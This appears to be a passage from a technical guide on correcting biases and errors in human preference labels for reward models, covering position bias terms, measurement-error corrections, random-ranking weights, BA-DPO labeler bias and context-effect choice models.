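Swapping the responses after the labels are collected does not remove the annotators' order bias. For a type of reward model that reads both responses together, Wang and colleagues added a copy of each example with the responses swapped and the label changed to match. This discourages the model from favoring a position, but if an annotator picked the worse response because it came second, that response is still marked as better in both the original and the copy.

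### Where a single bonus fails

A single bonus can't account for labelers who favor the earlier of two poor responses and the later of two good ones. Butler and Whelan describe a more flexible version that treats "A shown first" and "A shown second" as separate competitors. For 30 chatbots, this raises the number of quantities to estimate from 30 to 59, so the developer needs many more comparisons.

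The Bradley-Terry model has no term for ties, so Davidson's 1970 extension adds one. It makes a tie most likely when two items have equal scores and keeps the Bradley-Terry odds for votes that aren't ties. It is doubtful that this fits chatbots, because Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is simpler and, according to Butler and Whelan, can work well for estimating strengths alone.

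Estimates can also become infinite in the basic model when the items split into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. A developer who gives every response its own score and has one label per pair will have this problem from the start, because each winner won every comparison it was in. Reward models largely avoid it by learning from features that many responses share. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes free software that fits an order effect, along with methods for handling small samples and differences between judges.

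### A position term for rankings

The same idea extends to Plackett-Luce. Each item's score gets a bonus for its position on the screen, and at every step

chance of picking item i = e^(sᵢ + gᵢ) / sum of e^(sⱼ + gⱼ) over the items left

Here sᵢ is the item's score and gᵢ is the bonus for its position. Only differences between bonuses matter, so the developer fixes one at zero and estimates the other K − 1.

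In the earlier example, A, B and C have exponentiated scores of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose that appearing at the top of the screen doubles an item's weight.

| Item at the top | A ranked first | B ranked first | C ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| A | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Average over the three layouts | 56% | 29% | 15% |

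Rotating the items nearly restores the correct shares. To estimate the bonuses, the developer needs to assign items to positions at random and record the order shown for every ranking. A ranking of nine items has eight bonuses, which may change from one pick to the next. In the surveys on childhood qualities and nanotechnology, order affected choices of the best option more than choices of the worst, so using one set of bonuses for a whole ranking could overcorrect the lower ranks.

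### Swapped answers

A position term does not correct for mistakes that favor neither side. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) use repeated questions to derive a correction for these mistakes. They study surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, but the algebra applies to any choice between two options.

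Suppose each labeler really prefers one response, and a label reverses that preference with probability τ. Two labels from the same person on the same pair agree if both are right or both are reversed:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for the error rate gives

τ = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If a share p of labelers really prefer A, the recorded share combines those who prefer A and report it correctly with those who prefer B and report A by mistake:

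recorded share = p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)p

Rearranging gives the correction:

p = (recorded share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula for the recorded share shows that the recorded share's distance from 50 percent is the true share's distance multiplied by the attenuation factor 1 − 2τ.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68 percent of their choices after three days. That implies an error rate of (1 − √0.36)/2, or 20 percent. If 60 percent of labels in a project with the same error rate favor A, the corrected share for A is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 67 percent.

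This result is much less certain than it looks, because the 68 percent comes from 75 repeats by ten people. Even if the repeats were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 78 percent, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 77 down to 63 percent. The participants could also answer "about the same", which the formula doesn't allow for. If 10 of the 24 mismatches were moves to "about the same", agreement among the remaining repeats would be 78 percent, and the corrected share would fall to 63 percent.

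Developers should measure the error rate on their own task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average when they later saw the same pairs in reverse order. Similarity doesn't depend on order, so annotators had no side to favor.

### Assumptions behind the error rate

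The formula requires the error rate to be unrelated to which response people prefer, and it is easiest to apply if the rate is the same for every pair. To test this, Clayton and colleagues repeated the data collection of eight published studies, where agreement ranged from 73 to 81 percent. In a further experiment, they measured agreement on each of 48 combinations of news sources and headlines in two separate samples. The two sets of estimates correlated weakly (0.23), which could be chance, so there was little sign that some combinations were reliably harder than others. They also found no systematic evidence that people were less consistent when two profiles were similar.

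People comparing AI responses may make more errors on close pairs than on clear ones. In the ChatGPT retest, the repeat rates imply error rates of 15 percent for strong preferences and 29 percent for slight ones, although the difference could be due to chance. If close pairs do produce more errors, applying one average error rate to every pair will correct clear pairs too much and close pairs too little.

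Error rates vary between people. When Clayton and colleagues compared types of respondent instead of types of question, the error rates in the two samples correlated at 0.85. These differences can reverse comparisons between groups. If 65 percent of experts and 70 percent of crowdworkers really prefer A, but their error rates are 5 and 25 percent, the recorded shares are 63.5 and 60 percent, so the experts seem to like A more. Correcting for error changed the sign of the difference in about 5 percent of 4,422 comparisons between groups.

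The two answers must also be independent given the person's preference. Clayton and colleagues repeated the first question after several others, with the sides switched, and none of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing. Labelers are more likely to recognize a repeated pair of long responses. If they repeat their answer from memory, agreement rises and the formula underestimates the error. A longer gap between the two questions reduces this risk but leaves more time for preferences to change, and the formula counts any real change as a mistake.

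Switching the sides between repeats makes any position bias part of the estimated error rate. A moderate bias distorts the estimate only slightly. For a labeler who picks the better response 94 percent of the time when it comes first and 84 percent when it comes second, swapped repeats imply an error rate of 11.3 percent, close to the actual average of 11 percent. But a labeler with the 1.5-point bonus from the first table would choose the same response both times in only 32 percent of swapped repeats, and the formula would then require the square root of a negative number. Correcting for a strong bias requires a model with a position term instead.

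The most basic assumption is that everyone has a definite preference. Suppose every labeler leans slightly toward A and picks it 60 percent of the time. They would repeat their choice 52 percent of the time, so the correction would estimate a 40 percent error rate and raise A's share to 100 percent. That is the correct share of people who lean toward A, but it would be a very poor target for a Bradley-Terry reward model, which needs the 60 percent to learn that A's lead is small. The correction is better suited to reporting how many people prefer a model than to producing training data.

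The correction also increases random error. Dividing by 0.6 makes the margin of error at least 1.67 times as wide, so a lead that could be due to chance before the correction could still be due to chance afterward. In Clayton and colleagues' simulations, corrected estimates were closer to the truth overall in almost all cases, except when preferences were nearly even and errors were unusually common. *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* describes an R package that applies the method using one repeated question.

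### Random rankings

Atsusaka and Kim assume that some people rank thoughtfully and the rest answer at random. If r is the share of random rankings, then for any share or average taken from the data

thoughtful value = (recorded value − r × random value) / (1 − r)

When four items are shuffled, a careless person has a 25 percent chance of ranking any given item first, whatever pattern that person follows, so the random value is known. The share of careless people, r, is estimated from a question with a known answer, and was 31.6 percent in their survey. If 40 percent of rankings put one model's response first, the corrected share is (0.40 − 0.316 × 0.25)/0.684, or 47 percent.

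Atsusaka and Kim also describe a version that weights each ranking. It is more useful for training because it produces a weighted dataset instead of a single corrected number. The weight is a ranking's corrected share divided by its recorded share. With four items, each of the 24 orders makes up 4.2 percent of random answers. An order that makes up 10 percent of the data has a corrected share of 12.7 percent, so each ranking in that order gets a weight of 1.27. An order at 2 percent gets a weight of 0.5. An order at 1 percent would get a negative weight, which shows that the estimate of r is too high for that part of the data or that the sample is too small.

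The method needs shuffled items and a test question about as hard as the real one. For chatbot responses, the test might ask labelers to rank four answers with zero, one, two and three planted factual errors. If this is harder than ordinary ranking, careful labelers will fail it and r will be too high. The corrected results also describe only the careful labelers' preferences, and careless labelers may have preferred different responses if they had read them.

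Many labelers probably fall between the two types, choosing the best response carefully and then ordering the rest at random. The method would correct their first choices too much and their lower ranks too little.

For pairs, the formula is equivalent to Clayton and colleagues' correction, because a guess between two responses is wrong half the time. If 40 percent of labels were guesses, the error rate would be 20 percent. A developer who measures both the share of guesses and the error rate should correct for only one, because applying the correction twice would raise a recorded 60 percent to 67 and then to 78 percent.

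### More error at lower ranks

To allow for labelers who become less careful as they move down a ranking, a developer can give each pick its own consistency term:

chance of picking item i at step k = e^(μₖsᵢ) / sum of e^(μₖsⱼ) over the items left

Setting μ to 1 for the first pick fixes the scale. If μ is 0.5 for the second pick in the example with A, B and C, the chance that B beats C once A is gone falls from 67 to 59 percent, and the probability of the ranking A, B, C falls from 38 to 33 percent. A low μ makes surprising choices at that step more likely under the model, so those choices have less influence on the fitted scores.

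This requires full rankings and enough of them to estimate each μ along with the scores. It fails if labelers use different criteria at the bottom of the ranking, such as danger instead of insight, because no value of μ can correct for that change. Yan and Yoo's simulations also showed that assuming the wrong distribution of values can lower μ even when everyone ranks perfectly. *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* offers an alternative, a weighted M-estimator, that relies less on the shape of that distribution.

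A developer can check a low μ by having people compare the lower-ranked responses again as a separate pair. If they consistently prefer the same response, the low value probably reflects the model or the length of the ranking task rather than people finding the responses about equally good.

### Options nobody examined

For records from ordinary users, who may not look at every option, a developer can use inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each choice as

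weight = 1 / chance that a user examines that position

In the earlier example, where 90 percent of readers examine the first paper on a list and 45 percent examine the tenth, a download from first place counts as 1.11 downloads and one from tenth place as 2.22. The corrected download rate is then 20 percent for both papers.

The developer has to know how likely people are to examine a draft in each position. Eye tracking can measure this, and software can record whether a user opened each draft. Showing the same drafts in random positions costs less. If people choose drafts twice as often in first place as in tenth, and position affects only whether they look, then they examine first place twice as often as tenth. That ratio is enough to compare drafts.

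Trust bias makes this last step inaccurate. If people also favor a top result after examining several, the drop in choices reflects both effects, and the developer will overestimate how many users never looked. The weights may still be useful for ranking the drafts, since they undo the combined effect if it is the same for all drafts. It often won't be, because people stop reading when they find a good answer, so the chance that they examine the fourth draft depends on the first three.

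Weighting is also unreliable for positions that users rarely examine. If 2 percent of users look at the last draft, each choice of it counts as 50, so a few accidental clicks can decide the result. A developer can cap the weights, but this leaves some of the bias in place. If nobody looks at a draft, weighting can't recover what users would have thought of it.

### Bias terms for individual labelers

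Fitting a separate position term for each labeler reveals opposite leans that cancel out in the group average, but one person rarely provides enough data to estimate the term precisely. With 150 labels on evenly matched pairs, the margin of error on one person's term is about 0.32 log-odds, more than twice the 0.13 shift in HelpSteer2-Preference. A common compromise is to estimate a shared average plus a deviation for each person, and to pull uncertain deviations toward zero.

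Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, use such terms for biases toward features of the text, such as length. Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For labeler k,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + θₖ(δ_A − δ_B)))

Here δ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is the labeler's bias toward the feature. When both responses have the feature, the bias cancels out.

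It has been proved that preference labels can show how labelers' biases differ, but not the average bias they share. Suppose two labelers compare a long and a short answer, and their log-odds of choosing the long one are 1.5 and 0.5. Length may be worth nothing, in which case their biases are 1.5 and 0.5, or it may improve the answer by 1 point, in which case their biases are 0.5 and −0.5. Both explanations predict the same labels, so no amount of data can show which is right. The proof also requires that chains of shared comparisons link all the labelers.

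If the order of answers is random, a developer can treat the whole average preference for one position as bias, because position doesn't affect an answer's quality. Correcting for an average preference for longer answers requires a judgment about how much length is worth, since the extra length can make an answer better.

By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the chatbot before preference training, but the developer can choose a different target. Ferrara and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, a public dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 identified annotators. Ordinary DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average (a token is a word or part of one), and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. In a second test, with invented annotators whose biases were known, BA-DPO's estimates of individual biases had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the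 true ones.

For the trained chatbot, however, one bias term shared by all labelers worked about as well as a separate term for each. The chatbot's training data doesn't identify who judged which answer, so the chatbot can pick up only what labelers have in common. Separate terms are more useful for finding labelers who need retraining. Both versions correct only for features the developer specifies. The simulated annotators had two biases, and correcting for one left the other in the chatbot.

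*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model to correct AI judges. It treats an AI judge's score as a human preference score plus the influence of features such as length, and estimates that influence from a small set of human labels. The corrected judge matches people more closely, but it also inherits their biases. If the human labelers favored the response on the left, the method would not correct a judge that did the same.

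### Models that allow context effects

None of the methods so far lets a third response change the preference between two others. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, relax IIA by letting every option push every other option's score up or down:

score of A in a set = A's own score + the push on A from each other option present

The chance of choosing A is then its exponentiated score divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the options in the set, as in Plackett-Luce. If people choose A over B by 2 to 1 when shown only those two, but choose them equally often when C is added, the model can fit both results if C lowers A's score by 0.69 relative to B's.

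Seshadri and colleagues test IIA by checking whether the pushes improve the fit by more than chance would. In simulations where IIA was true, the test wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as it should. The test strongly rejected IIA in two datasets of travel choices from San Francisco.

To estimate how each response changes the appeal of the others, the data must include sets of more than one size. Suppose people always see A, B and C together and choose them 80, 10 and 10 percent of the time. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) implies that people shown only A and B would choose A eight times as often as B. Without IIA, any split between the two is possible. Datasets that always show four responses, or always two, therefore can't be used to estimate these effects.

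Even two set sizes may be too few to estimate the model. With four responses, it has 11 quantities to estimate, but showing every pair and the full set gives only nine independent choice shares, six from the pairs and three from the full set. Adding the four possible sets of three gives eight more. With nine responses, the model would have 71 quantities to estimate, compared with 8 under Plackett-Luce, and a developer would have to collect new choice data for each prompt.

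A model can learn how options affect one another's appeal from features that responses to different prompts share, such as length, so it doesn't have to start afresh with each prompt. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network. Its designer decides whether the network includes only the effects of individual options on one another or also the effects of combinations, as when a very short and a very long answer together make a medium one attractive. The network matched or beat earlier models at predicting choices, but more flexible models can also fit noise as if it were a context effect, so developers should test them on choice sets that weren't used in training.

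Preference data can fail a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even if every labeler has fixed preferences, because near-duplicate answers split votes. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that context changed labelers' preferences. To separate the two explanations, the developer needs the same people to judge the same pair in different sets, with enough repeats to measure how often they change their answers when the set stays the same.

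A developer who finds context effects still has to choose a score for training, because a chatbot usually shows its user one answer. The statistical model can estimate a response's score with all context effects removed, but no labeler ever compared responses under that condition.
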